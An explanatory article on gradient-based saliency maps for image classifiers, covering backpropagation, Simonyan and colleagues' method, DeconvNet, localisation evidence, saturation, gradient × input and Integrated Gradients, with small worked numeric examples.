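# Saliency maps: how gradients highlight the inputs behind a neural network's decision, and what they can and cannot show

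## What is a saliency map?

A saliency map is a picture that shows which parts of an input most influence a neural network's output. If a network has labelled a photograph "dog", the map holds one number for each pixel of the photograph. Software usually displays the map as a heat map, with high numbers bright. Saliency maps can also cover the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists other names for them, including "sensitivity map", "pixel attribution map" and "feature relevance".

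Vision scientists also use "saliency map" to mean a prediction of where people will look in a scene, which they check against eye-tracking recordings. That is a different subject, since it concerns human viewers rather than how a classifier works.

*Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024), a set of course notes, begins with the 2012 victory of a network named AlexNet in ImageNet, a contest in naming the objects in photographs. Simpler models used inputs such as age or heart rate and calculated their output in a way that a person could follow. AlexNet's inputs were pixels, which mean little individually, and its computation was too long to follow. Explaining why it chose a certain label therefore required analysing the network after training, and a saliency map is one of the tools for doing so.

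### Images, scores and probabilities

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. Krishna (2026), in *Image Classification*, a University of Washington lecture, uses the example of an 800 by 600 pixel colour photograph. Each pixel has three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue, so the list has 1.44 million numbers.

A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one number for each class. This number is the class score, or logit, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The simplest classifier is linear. For each class, it multiplies the pixel values by that class's own set of weights, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. Krishna gives the example of a four-pixel image with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and the bias is 3.2, so the dog score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0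 + 3.2 = 437.9. The cat score is −96.8 and the ship score is about 61, so the classifier labels the image "dog".

Scores like these can be any size and can be negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score, which makes every value positive, and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, which makes the results add up to 1. A course page from Calvin University compares this to turning players' skill scores into their chances of winning. Two classes with scores of 2 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Because the sum includes every class, a fall in the cat score can raise the probability of "dog" even if the dog score stays the same.

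A neural network stacks many linear steps with a simple non-linear function between them. Without that function, the stack would be equivalent to a single linear step. The usual choice is ReLU, written max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in the linear steps until the outputs fit the labels of many example images, and the weights stay fixed after that.

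### Gradients and backpropagation

A derivative measures how much a function's output changes per unit of change in an input, when that change is very small. A function with many inputs has one derivative for each input, and the gradient is the full list of these derivatives.

*An Exercise in Backpropagation* (Nerrise, 2026), a set of Stanford course slides, computes the gradient of (x + y) · z at x = −2, y = 5 and z = −4. Going forward, the sum is 3 and the output is −12. The calculation then works backwards from the output, starting with the multiplication. Each unit added to the sum changes the output by −4, the value of z, and each unit added to z changes it by 3, the value of the sum. Adding a unit to x or y adds a unit to the sum, so the gradient is (−4, −4, 3). Raising x from −2 to −1.9 confirms the first value, since the output moves from −12 to −12.4.

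Backpropagation computes the derivative of the output with respect to each input. At every step, it multiplies the derivative passed back from the output side by the derivative of that step. A ReLU passes the derivative through unchanged if its input was positive and sets it to zero otherwise. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all the inputs, however many there are, which makes the method practical for images.

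Engineers mostly use backpropagation to train networks, differentiating the error with respect to the weights. To make a saliency map, they keep the weights fixed and differentiate a class score with respect to the pixels. The result, called the input gradient, has the same shape as the image, so they can display it as one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) built the standard saliency map from the input gradient in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

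In a linear classifier, the derivative of the score with respect to a pixel is that pixel's weight, which is the same for every image. In a network with ReLUs, the derivative can change from one image to another. Suppose the score is max(0, a − 3) + 2b, where a and b are the inputs. At a = 5, the gradient is (1, 2). At a = 1, the ReLU is off and the gradient is (0, 2), so a seems not to matter. A gradient therefore describes a network at one particular input.

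### One decision or the whole model

Saliency maps are a type of feature attribution method. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) defines such a method as any rule that takes a model and an input and returns one real number for each component of the input. Even a rule that returned random numbers would qualify. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, defines attribution more strictly, as decomposing a single prediction into contributions from the features. It distinguishes attribution from interpretability, which it treats as a property of the model, namely how far a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure alone. The stricter definition of attribution applies only if the numbers are shares of the prediction, and a list of derivatives need not be.

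On either definition, an attribution explains one output for one input. The term "saliency map" has also been used for descriptions of a whole model. In *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) defined the saliency of an input as the change in the network's training error when that input is removed. They trained a network on 64 brain scans, from eight people scanned eight times each, to predict how fast the person had been moving their eyes. The map highlighted the visual cortex. Because this single map covered the network and all its training data, it could not show why the network had made a particular prediction for a particular scan.

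Simonyan and colleagues made the same distinction in their paper. One of their techniques generates an artificial image that scores highly for a class such as "dog", to show what the network has learned about dogs in general. Their saliency map is computed from an actual photograph and applies only to that photograph.

### Explaining a classification by its local gradient

Researchers had used derivatives to rank inputs for some time before anyone applied them to photographs. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) cites work from 1995 and 2003 for sensitivity analysis, which scores each input by its squared derivative. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010) made the local gradient a general method for explaining single decisions. They pointed out that most methods of the time found the features that mattered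 across a whole data set, and that only decision trees could show why one item had received its label.

For two classes, they defined the explanation vector for an input x as the gradient of p at x, where p(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the positive class. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the absolute value shows how strongly. They differentiated the probability, whereas Simonyan and colleagues later differentiated the class score.

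A toy example shows why the word "local" matters. The data are points in a square, and those inside a right-angled triangle form the positive class. Baehrens and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model (not a neural network) that gives a smooth probability at every point. The horizontal and vertical coordinates matter equally for the task as a whole. Near one of the triangle's two shorter sides, though, the gradient points almost entirely along one coordinate, because a small step across that side changes the classification while a step parallel to it has almost no effect. Near the other short side, the gradient points almost entirely along the other coordinate. Along the hypotenuse and at the corners, both coordinates affect the classification. The important feature therefore depends on where the input lies, and the global answer would mislead someone asking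 about a point near one of the short sides.

The same thing happened with real data. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict which ones cause mutations in DNA, using counts of 142 molecular substructures, and then computed explanation vectors for 4,512 others. When they ranked the substructures by average gradient, nine of the ten known to cause mutations ranked near the top. One of these was the epoxide group, but in steroids that contain an epoxide, almost all the gradients for it were slightly below zero. Toxicologists already knew that steroids are immune to this effect. The exception was visible in the individual explanations but not in the average over all compounds.

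They also tried the method on handwritten digits, which brings it close to a saliency map in the modern sense. The classifier had to tell a 2 from an 8 in images of 16 by 16 pixels. For one of the 2s, the explanation vector highlighted blank pixels where adding strokes would turn the 2 into an 8.

Baehrens and colleagues acknowledged that a gradient explains the model, which may be wrong about the world, and that a single outlier in the training data can distort both the model and its gradients. In the mutation result, for example, a positive gradient for a substructure means that the classifier's predicted probability rises with it. Laboratory experiments are needed to determine whether the substructure damages DNA. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* identifies the confusion of attributions with causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

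The other limit is that a gradient can be zero at a point where a feature matters. Baehrens and colleagues imagined three clusters of points in a row, with the middle one belonging to a different class from its neighbours. Only the horizontal coordinate separates the classes. At the centre of the middle cluster the probability is at its peak, so its slope and the explanation vector are both zero. Second derivatives can show that the horizontal direction matters, but not whether to go left or right. They do not help if the probability is flat over a whole region.

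### Three questions for one heat map

Suppose a saliency map for a photograph of a dog is bright on the ears. Readers may conclude that small changes to the ears would alter the dog score, that a large part of the score came from the ears, or that the network would no longer classify the image as a dog without them. People easily confuse these interpretations because the phrase "the important pixels" fits all three.

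*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the example of a car detector to distinguish two questions. Sensitivity analysis is used to answer "what makes this image more/less a car?", and the more basic question is "what makes this image a car?" Answering the basic question requires a comparison image, because a pixel can only have produced part of a score relative to some image in which it had a different value. Molnar's chapter describes methods that use such an image, often plain grey or black, and divide the difference in score among the pixels. A third question is which pixels the network needs, and answering it requires removing pixels, for instance by covering them with a grey square, and running the network again.

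*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers state their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it, before they choose a method. The paper is about the internals of language models, but the advice fits saliency maps well because each of the three readings has its own estimand.

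Even in Krishna's four-pixel classifier, which pixel matters most depends on how importance is measured. The dog score is most sensitive to the third pixel, which has the largest weight, 2.1. Relative to a black image, the second pixel contributes most of the score, 300.3 of the 437.9 points. Yet no single pixel is necessary for the label "dog". Setting the second pixel to zero lowers the dog score to 137.6, which is still above the cat score of 18.7 and the ship score of 3, and setting any other single pixel to zero also leaves the label unchanged.

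## How is the gradient saliency map computed?

Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on one class score. In a linear classifier, like the four-pixel one above, the weights give this ranking. For a deep network, the researchers computed the linear function that best matches the network near the photograph and used that function's weights.

### From a linear model to a deep network

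A linear classifier computes the score of class c as

S_c(I) = w_cᵀI + b_c.

Here, I is the image as a list of numbers, w_c holds the weights for the class, b_c is the bias, and w_cᵀI is the weighted sum of the pixel values. Simonyan and colleagues measured each pixel's importance by the absolute value of its weight.

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, because the effect of a pixel depends on the others. It does have a slope for each pixel at any given photograph I₀. A first-order Taylor expansion uses these slopes to build a linear function that agrees with the network at I₀, both in its value and in its slopes:

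S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + wᵀ(I − I₀) = wᵀI + b,

where w is the derivative of S_c with respect to the image, evaluated at I₀, and b = S_c(I₀) − wᵀI₀. The constant b collects what is left over and plays no part in the map.

One backward pass computes all of w. Estimating it by nudging each input in turn would take 150,528 extra runs of the network for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

Simonyan and colleagues also interpreted the pixels with large derivatives in w as the ones that need to change least to affect the score most. This follows from the definition of a derivative. They also expected such pixels to lie on the object, which does not follow from the mathematics, because a network could be just as sensitive to the grass around a dog as to the dog. That expectation has to be tested empirically, and they offered some evidence for it, discussed below.

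### A worked example with three pixels

A very small network is enough to show each step. It has three grey pixels, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and two hidden units:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1)
- S = 2h₁ − h₂

For the image x = (3, 1, 0.5), the first ReLU receives 2 and the second receives 0.5. Both are positive, so h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0.5, and the score is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5.

The backward pass starts at the score S, whose derivative is 2 with respect to h₁ and −1 with respect to h₂. Both ReLUs had positive inputs, so these derivatives pass through unchanged. Pixel x₁ enters only h₁, with a plus sign, so its derivative is 2. Pixel x₂ enters h₁ with a minus sign and h₂ with a plus sign, so its derivative is −2 − 1 = −3. Pixel x₃ enters only h₂, with a plus sign, so its derivative is −1.

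The gradient is therefore (2, −3, −1), and the linear approximation is S ≈ 2x₁ − 3x₂ − x₃ + 1. Taking the absolute value of each component gives the saliency map (2, 3, 1).

The brightest pixel is x₂, because a small change to it moves the score more than the same change to either of the other pixels. The map doesn't show whether the score rises or falls. Raising x₂ to 1.1 lowers the score from 3.5 to 3.2, so it would be a mistake to read the pixel's brightness as evidence for this class.

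If we lower x₃ to −0.5 and leave the other two pixels alone, the second ReLU receives −0.5 and switches off. (Pixel values can be negative because engineers often subtract the average training image first, as Simonyan and colleagues did.) The score rises to 4, the gradient becomes (2, −2, 0) and the map becomes (2, 2, 0). In the map, x₃ is now black and x₂ has dimmed from 3 to 2, even though the value of x₂ hasn't changed.

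In this example, the linear approximation is exact as x₃ falls from 0.5 to 0. Below 0 the second unit is off, so the approximation is wrong. At x₃ = −0.5 it gives a score of 4.5, but the true score is 4. Any network made only of linear steps and ReLUs is exactly linear until some unit switches on or off, and then the slopes change abruptly.

### One value per pixel

In a grey image, each pixel has one derivative, and its absolute value goes straight into the map. A colour pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three absolute values:

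M_ij = max over channels k of |w_ijk|,

where i is the row and j is the column. A pixel with derivatives 0.1, −0.7 and 0.1 gets the value 0.7.

Simonyan and colleagues' network classified a photograph by processing ten overlapping crops of it and combining the results. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe a similar scheme in more detail. They resize the photograph, cut a 256 by 256 pixel square from its centre, take 224 by 224 pixel crops from the four corners and the middle of that square, and add a mirror image of each. Simonyan and colleagues computed a saliency map for each of their ten crops and averaged the maps. Because they took absolute values before averaging, a pixel with a positive derivative in one crop and a negative one in another stays bright. Averaging the raw gradients first would let the two cancel.

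In pseudocode, the whole method is:

```
function gradient_map(network, image, c):
    S = network(image)[c]              # class score, before softmax
    w = derivative of S with respect to image

# rows x columns x channels
    return max over channels of |w|    # rows x columns

c = class to explain                   # the same class for every crop
maps = []
for crop in ten_crops(photograph):
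    m = gradient_map(network, crop, c)
    maps.append(m, mirrored and shifted back into place)
M = average of maps
```

Most later users skip the crops and call the function once on the whole image.

### Why the class score and not the probability

The pseudocode differentiates the score before softmax. Simonyan and colleagues gave a reason for preferring the score, but for their other technique, which generates an artificial image to represent a class. They started from an image of zeros and adjusted its pixels to maximise S_c(I) − λ‖I‖², where the second term penalises large pixel values. Maximising the probability of "dog" instead could succeed by lowering the scores of the other classes, without making the image any more like a dog. When they tried maximising the probability, the results were "not visually prominent".

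The saliency map also uses the class score rather than the softmax probability. The paper gives no separate reason for this choice, but the same concern applies, because the gradient of a softmax probability also depends on the gradients of the other classes' scores.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) includes an exercise comparing the score and the probability in a simpler case, a classifier with one score and a sigmoid, the two-class counterpart of softmax. By the chain rule, switching from the score to the probability p multiplies every pixel's derivative by the same number, p(1 − p), so the map keeps its pattern and only its overall brightness changes.

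### Choices that an implementer must report

Researchers use the names "saliency" and "vanilla gradient" for calculations that differ from the original. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) defines its "VanillaGrad" baseline as the sum of the absolute derivatives over the colour channels, whereas Simonyan and colleagues took the maximum. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025) cites Simonyan and colleagues for its "Saliency" maps but keeps the sign of each derivative.

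These differences can change which pixel ranks highest. The pixel above has derivatives 0.1, −0.7 and 0.1. If a second pixel has 0.5 in all three channels, the first is brighter under the maximum rule, at 0.7 against 0.5. Summing the absolute values makes the second brighter, at 1.5 against 0.9. Summing the signed values gives the first pixel −0.5, so it counts against the class.

Whether to keep the derivative's sign depends on the images. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that MNIST's handwritten digits are always white on black, so a positive derivative consistently means that brightening that pixel favours the digit. In photographs, the sign can depend on whether the object is lighter or darker than its background. A white ball on a dark background gives positive derivatives, while a dark ball on a bright background gives negative ones. They found that absolute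 values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs.

The saliency map also depends on how the input is scaled. Engineers often divide each colour channel by its standard deviation before passing the image to the network. The derivative with respect to the rescaled value then differs from the derivative with respect to the original pixel value by a different factor for each channel. The maximum across channels may therefore fall on red in one implementation and on blue in another.

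Smilkov and colleagues observed that a few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest. If the colour scale runs up to the largest value, the map may look almost entirely black, so they cap the values at the 99th percentile. Software also commonly stretches each map to span the full range from dark to bright. Equal brightness in two maps then no longer means equal sensitivity, because a photograph whose gradients are all tiny looks as vivid as one with large gradients.

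When averaging saliency maps over crops, an implementer should divide each pixel's total by the number of crops that contain it. With the crops that Zeiler and Fergus describe, a pixel in the middle of the photograph falls inside all ten, but a pixel at a corner falls inside only two. Dividing by ten everywhere would darken the edges for reasons unrelated to the network.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes a ten-item reporting checklist that covers most of this. Researchers who follow it report which output they attribute (a class score, a probability or a loss) and whether they took absolute values, normalised, clipped, smoothed or aggregated the numbers before display. If their method uses random sampling, they also report the number of samples and the random seeds. The basic gradient map involves no sampling, so two people who make the same choices for the same trained network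 should get the same map, up to rounding.

### The relation to DeconvNet

Zeiler and Fergus had published another way to project a network's activity back onto the image, called a deconvolutional network or DeconvNet. They used it to find what pattern in a photograph had activated a particular unit inside the network. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure is almost the same as computing a gradient.

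Both methods apply to convolutional networks, which contain two kinds of layer that the three-pixel example lacks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A max-pooling layer divides the result into small neighbourhoods and keeps only the largest value in each.

To use a DeconvNet, Zeiler and Fergus run the photograph through the network, choose one unit, and set all other units in its layer to zero. They then work back towards the pixels, undoing each layer in turn. Simonyan and colleagues compared each backward step with the corresponding step of backpropagation.

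For max-pooling, Zeiler and Fergus record the position of each maximum during the forward run in "switches", and send the signal back to that position. Backpropagation does the same, because the other values in the neighbourhood didn't affect the output and so have a derivative of zero. For convolution, a DeconvNet applies the same filter flipped vertically and horizontally, as backpropagation does.

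At the ReLU they differ. Let X be the input to the ReLU in the forward run and R the signal arriving from the output side. The two rules are:

- Backpropagation: pass R if X > 0, otherwise pass 0.
- DeconvNet: pass R if R > 0, otherwise pass 0.

Backpropagation thus checks whether the unit was active for this photograph, while a DeconvNet checks the sign of the returning signal. The four possible cases look like this:

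| Input to the ReLU | Signal coming back | Backpropagation passes | DeconvNet passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Zeiler and Fergus chose their rule because they thought a valid reconstruction of a ReLU's outputs, which are never negative, should not be negative either. That is reasonable for reconstruction, but the result is no longer a derivative of anything in the network. Mahendran and Vedaldi make this point in *Salient deconvolutional networks*. They compare eight variants of the backward pass and find that, of the three they single out, only the gradient version has an immediate interpretation.

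In the three-pixel network at x = (3, 1, 0.5), the signals coming back to the two hidden units are 2 and −1. The DeconvNet rule passes the 2 and blocks the −1, so it gives (2, −2, 0) at the pixels, whereas the gradient is (2, −3, −1). The rule assigns x₃ a value of 0, although raising x₃ lowers the score.

Swapping the first two pixels gives x = (1, 3, 0.5). The first hidden unit is now off, and a small change to x₁ has no effect. The gradient is (0, −1, −1). The DeconvNet result is still (2, −2, 0). In this network it would be the same for every image, because the rule does not depend on the forward run.

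A real DeconvNet depends on the photograph mainly through the max-pooling switches. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network without max-pooling and found that the DeconvNet method failed to produce sharp, recognisable images for its higher layers. So they applied both ReLU conditions at once, a method called Guided Backpropagation.

Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the pictures that the two original rules produce. The gradient gave a fuzzy patch in roughly the right place, while the DeconvNet rule reproduced edges and object shapes but spread over more of the image. They also noted that a DeconvNet passes the signal unchanged through AlexNet's contrast-normalising layers, whereas backpropagation would differentiate them. The comparison by Simonyan and colleagues leaves out this difference, but it had little effect on the pictures.

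Simonyan and colleagues regarded the gradient as more general than the method Zeiler and Fergus had used to visualise units in convolutional layers, since the gradient works for a unit in any layer. The saliency map explains a classification because it starts from a class score in the final layer.

### The evidence from locating objects

Simonyan and colleagues offered two kinds of evidence that their maps are informative. One was a set of maps for randomly selected photographs from the ImageNet test set, each computed for the class with the highest score. The network was much like AlexNet and was trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The bright areas tend to fall on the object, but the paper does not measure this. Smilkov and colleagues later called the match between raw gradient maps and the regions a person would pick out "rough at best".

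The other evidence was a result in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where a program has to name the main object in a photograph and draw a box around it. Their network was trained only on image labels, without any boxes. They turned each map into a box as follows.

1. They took the pixels above the 95% quantile of the map, the brightest twentieth, as a sample of the object's colours.
2. They took the pixels below the 30% quantile as a sample of the background's colours. The remaining 65% of pixels went into neither sample.
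3. They ran GraphCut, a segmentation algorithm, which used the two colour samples to divide the whole image into object and background.
4. They kept the largest connected piece of the object region and drew the smallest box that contained it.

They repeated this for each of the network's five most likely classes. They included the colour step because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face. GraphCut could extend the region to the rest of the dog if its fur was a similar colour.

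The contest allowed five guesses per photograph, each with a class and a box. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a guess was correct if the class was right and the box overlapped the true one by more than 0.5. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. For example, two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by a third of its width, have an overlap of exactly 0.5, so the guess fails.

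The saliency method had an error of 46.4%. The winner, the New York University system in *OverFeat* (2013), learned from the boxes and had an error of 29.9%. According to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*, these were the only two teams in that part of the contest. Simonyan and colleagues also compared the saliency method with their entry from the year before, which had learned from boxes and had an error of 50.0% on the same data. They presented the improvement as a success for a simple method that needed no boxes.

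The comparison with 2012 flatters the maps, though. A guess with the wrong class fails however good its box is, and the 2013 network was much better at naming objects. Setting the classification errors next to the localisation errors separates the two:

| Entry | True class not among five guesses | Localisation error | Right box when the class was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford 2012, trained on boxes | 27.0% | 50.0% | about 68% |
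| Oxford 2013, saliency maps | 17.7% | 46.4% | about 65% |
| *OverFeat* 2013, trained on boxes | 15.7% | 29.9% | about 83% |

The last column divides the share of photographs with a correct box by the share with a correct class. It is approximate, because the teams may not have used the same system for both tasks. On these figures, the whole gain over 2012 came from better classification, and the saliency maps placed the box slightly less accurately than the older method. Coming that close without any boxes in training is still a meaningful result. But Simonyan and colleagues did not report results for a fixed box in the middle of the photograph or for GraphCut with a cruder starting point, so it is hard to tell how much of the 65% was due to the gradient.

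A more basic problem with using this result as evidence about explanations is that the contest compares a box with the place where a person says the object is, and doesn't check what the network used. If a network recognised sheep by the grass around them, an accurate map of what it used would be bright on the grass, and the resulting box would fail. A map that always highlighted the most prominent object would do well even if the network had not used that object.

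Mahendran and Vedaldi found that gradient maps come close to this second possibility. They ran a photograph through AlexNet and recorded which ReLUs were on and where each maximum lay. Then they started the backward pass from a random unit instead of the most active one, and then from a random mixture of all the units. The maps barely changed, particularly when the pass started from the deeper layers. They highlighted whatever recognisable object was in the foreground, even when the pass started from the unit for another class. Combined with a segmentation algorithm similar to GraphCut, maps of this kind separated objects from their backgrounds nearly as well as the best methods of the time. So a map can be good at finding objects while containing little information about the class it is supposed to explain.

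Testing whether a saliency map shows a network's reasons requires a network whose reasons are known. Birchfield builds a small example by training a network to tell cats from automobiles, with a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top-left corner of every automobile image in the training set. The trained network gets 98.0% of test images right when the automobiles have the square but only 63.0% when they don't, so it clearly depends on the square. On marked images, the brightest point of its saliency map falls inside the square 96.0% of the time, compared with 0% for a network trained on the same photographs without squares.

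On unmarked test images, the map's brightest point still falls in that corner 56.0% of the time, although there is no square there. This makes sense if the map shows sensitivity, because changing the brightness of that corner would change the score. The map does not show that something in the corner led the network to its answer.

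## Does a bright pixel mean that the pixel contributed to the score?

A bright pixel did not necessarily contribute to the score, because brightness in a gradient map measures how sensitive the score is to changes in that pixel. In a linear classifier, for example, a black pixel with a large weight is bright in the map but adds nothing to the score because its value is zero. The opposite is common in deep networks, where a pixel can contribute a great deal even though its derivative is zero.

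### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

At x = 0 the ReLU outputs 1, so f is 0. f rises with x until both reach 1, then stays at 1, so it is still 1 at x = 2. Since x is the only input, it must account for the whole rise from 0 to 1. But the ReLU is off at x = 2, so the derivative there is 0 and a gradient map would show x as black. This effect is called saturation.

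The same problem arises when the function is nearly flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1.

The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* shows saturation in a 22-layer image classifier. The network labelled a photograph "fireboat" with probability 0.999961. The bloggers multiplied each pixel value by its derivative, and the products added up to 0.000046. The most prominent pixels lay below a bridge and had no obvious connection with the boat. The bloggers then scaled the photograph's brightness down to black and found that almost all of the rise in probability happened below 20% brightness. The gradients highlighted the boat and its spout of water in those dim versions. The area around the boat gained importance nearer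 full brightness.

Softmax causes much of that flatness, though. The bloggers differentiated the probability, whereas Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the class score. Differentiating the probability p multiplies every derivative by p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is close to 1 and is about 0.000039 here. Dividing the sum by this factor gives about 1.2 in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), while the prediction has log-odds of about 10.2. The sum therefore still falls short of the prediction, but by a factor of about nine rather than twenty thousand.

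### Signs and interactions

Taking absolute values hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. In the three-pixel network, the signed derivative of −3 for x₂ shows that brightening x₂ would lower the score, but not whether its present value of 1 has raised or lowered it. That depends on the value we compare it with. Setting x₂ to 0 would raise the score, so relative to black, the present value has lowered it. Setting x₂ to 2 would cut the score from 3.5 to 0.5, so relative to that brighter value, the present value has raised it.

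Derivatives also miss interactions, because each one describes a change in a single input while the others stay fixed. Suppose the output is min(1, a + b) and both inputs are 1. The sum is 2 but the output is capped at 1, so both derivatives are 0. Removing either input leaves the output at 1, but removing both drops it to 0. Photographs contain the same kind of redundancy. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, point out that a bicycle is still recognisable with any one pixel missing, but much harder to recognise without a wheel. The wheel's importance can't be worked out from the importance of its individual pixels.

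One remedy is to score pairs of inputs using second derivatives. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes one such method, called Integrated Hessians. But a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs, too many for anyone to inspect.

### Gradient × input

The simplest way to turn sensitivities into contributions is to multiply each input by its derivative. This calculation, called gradient × input, is the one in the fireboat example. For a linear model, it gives each weight times its feature value, the quantity practitioners usually inspect when they debug such a model.

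In the three-pixel network, the input is (3, 1, 0.5) and the gradient is (2, −3, −1), so gradient × input is (6, −3, −0.5). Pixel x₁ now ranks first, ahead of x₂. But the three products add up to 2.5, while the score is 3.5.

The missing point comes from a bias, which belongs to no pixel. The second hidden unit computes ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1), and the derivative of the score with respect to the bias of −1 is also −1, so the bias contributes (−1) × (−1) = 1. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that the output of every ReLU network equals the sum of gradient × input over the inputs plus the sum of gradient × bias over the biases. In a ReLU network with no biases, gradient × input therefore sums exactly to the output.

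Ordinary networks have many explicit biases, as well as hidden ones such as the running averages that normalisation layers subtract. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that the hidden biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. Their method, FullGrad, adds the bias terms to the saliency map at the positions of the units they belong to.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues took a different approach. If the gradient at the input is misleading because the function has flattened out there, it makes sense to look at the gradient on the way up as well. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the input x. It averages each input's derivative along the way and multiplies the average by the distance that the input has moved:

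IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average derivative is ½, and multiplying it by the input's change of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the output.

In the three-pixel network, the path from a black image is α × (3, 1, 0.5), with α going from 0 to 1. The first hidden unit is on along the whole path. The second unit's input is 1.5α − 1, so it switches on at α = 2/3. The gradient is (2, −2, 0) for the first two thirds of the path and (2, −3, −1) for the last third, which averages to (2, −2.33, −0.33). Multiplying this average by the pixel values gives (6, −2.33, −0.17), which sums to 3.5.

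The attributions from Integrated Gradients add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in score from the baseline x′ to the input x. This property is called completeness. It holds because each small step along the path changes the score by the sum, over the pixels, of each pixel's derivative times its step. Adding up all the steps gives the whole change in score, and Integrated Gradients divides that change among the pixels.

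Software replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points. With a single point at the input and a black baseline, the result is gradient × input. In the three-pixel network, two evenly spaced points give a sum of 3.25 and ten give 3.4. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise users to check the sum and add points if it is not close enough to the correct value.

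They also used the method to find faults in two networks. A network that sorted questions by type had learned to treat the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. This happened because the architecture did not fully combine each atom's features with those of its neighbours.

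### The choice of baseline

A contribution is always relative to a baseline, which the user of Integrated Gradients must choose. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that scores close to zero and contains no signal. A low score alone isn't enough, because a slightly altered photograph of a microscope can also score zero for "elephant". If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope. Sundararajan and colleagues used black for images and an all-zero vector for text, although random noise also meets their conditions for images.

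A black baseline has the drawback that any pixel that is black in the photograph gets an attribution of 0, because x_i − x′_i is 0, no matter how the network uses that pixel. If a network recognises a black cat by its fur, the fur gets almost no attribution.

The three-pixel network shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose every pixel in the baseline image is 1. Pixel x₂ already has that value, so its attribution is zero, even though it was the brightest pixel in the gradient map. Pixel x₃ is darker than the baseline, and its attribution changes from negative to positive.

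| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 2 | 3 | 1 | – | – |
| Gradient × input | 6 | −3 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 from black |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 6 | −2.33 | −0.17 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, all pixels 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Both versions of Integrated Gradients are correct, each for its own baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a finding by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee that changing the baseline from zero to the average image can reverse the sign of most attributions. The survey lists several alternatives, including a blurred copy of the photograph and an average over many baselines drawn from the training data. Blurring has some appeal because a straight path from black passes through dim images unlike the training data, and the network's gradients on those images may mean little.

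For a linear model, the derivative is the same everywhere on the path, so Integrated Gradients is simply (x_i − x′_i) × w_i. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) includes an extra factor of ½ in this formula by mistake. With that factor, the attributions would add up to only half the change in the score.

### Choosing a method by its properties

Sundararajan and colleagues listed requirements, called axioms, that any good attribution should meet, because they could not find a satisfactory experiment for testing attributions. If deleting the highlighted pixels barely changes the score, the attribution may be wrong, but the network may also be behaving oddly, or the damaged image may be unlike anything in the training data.

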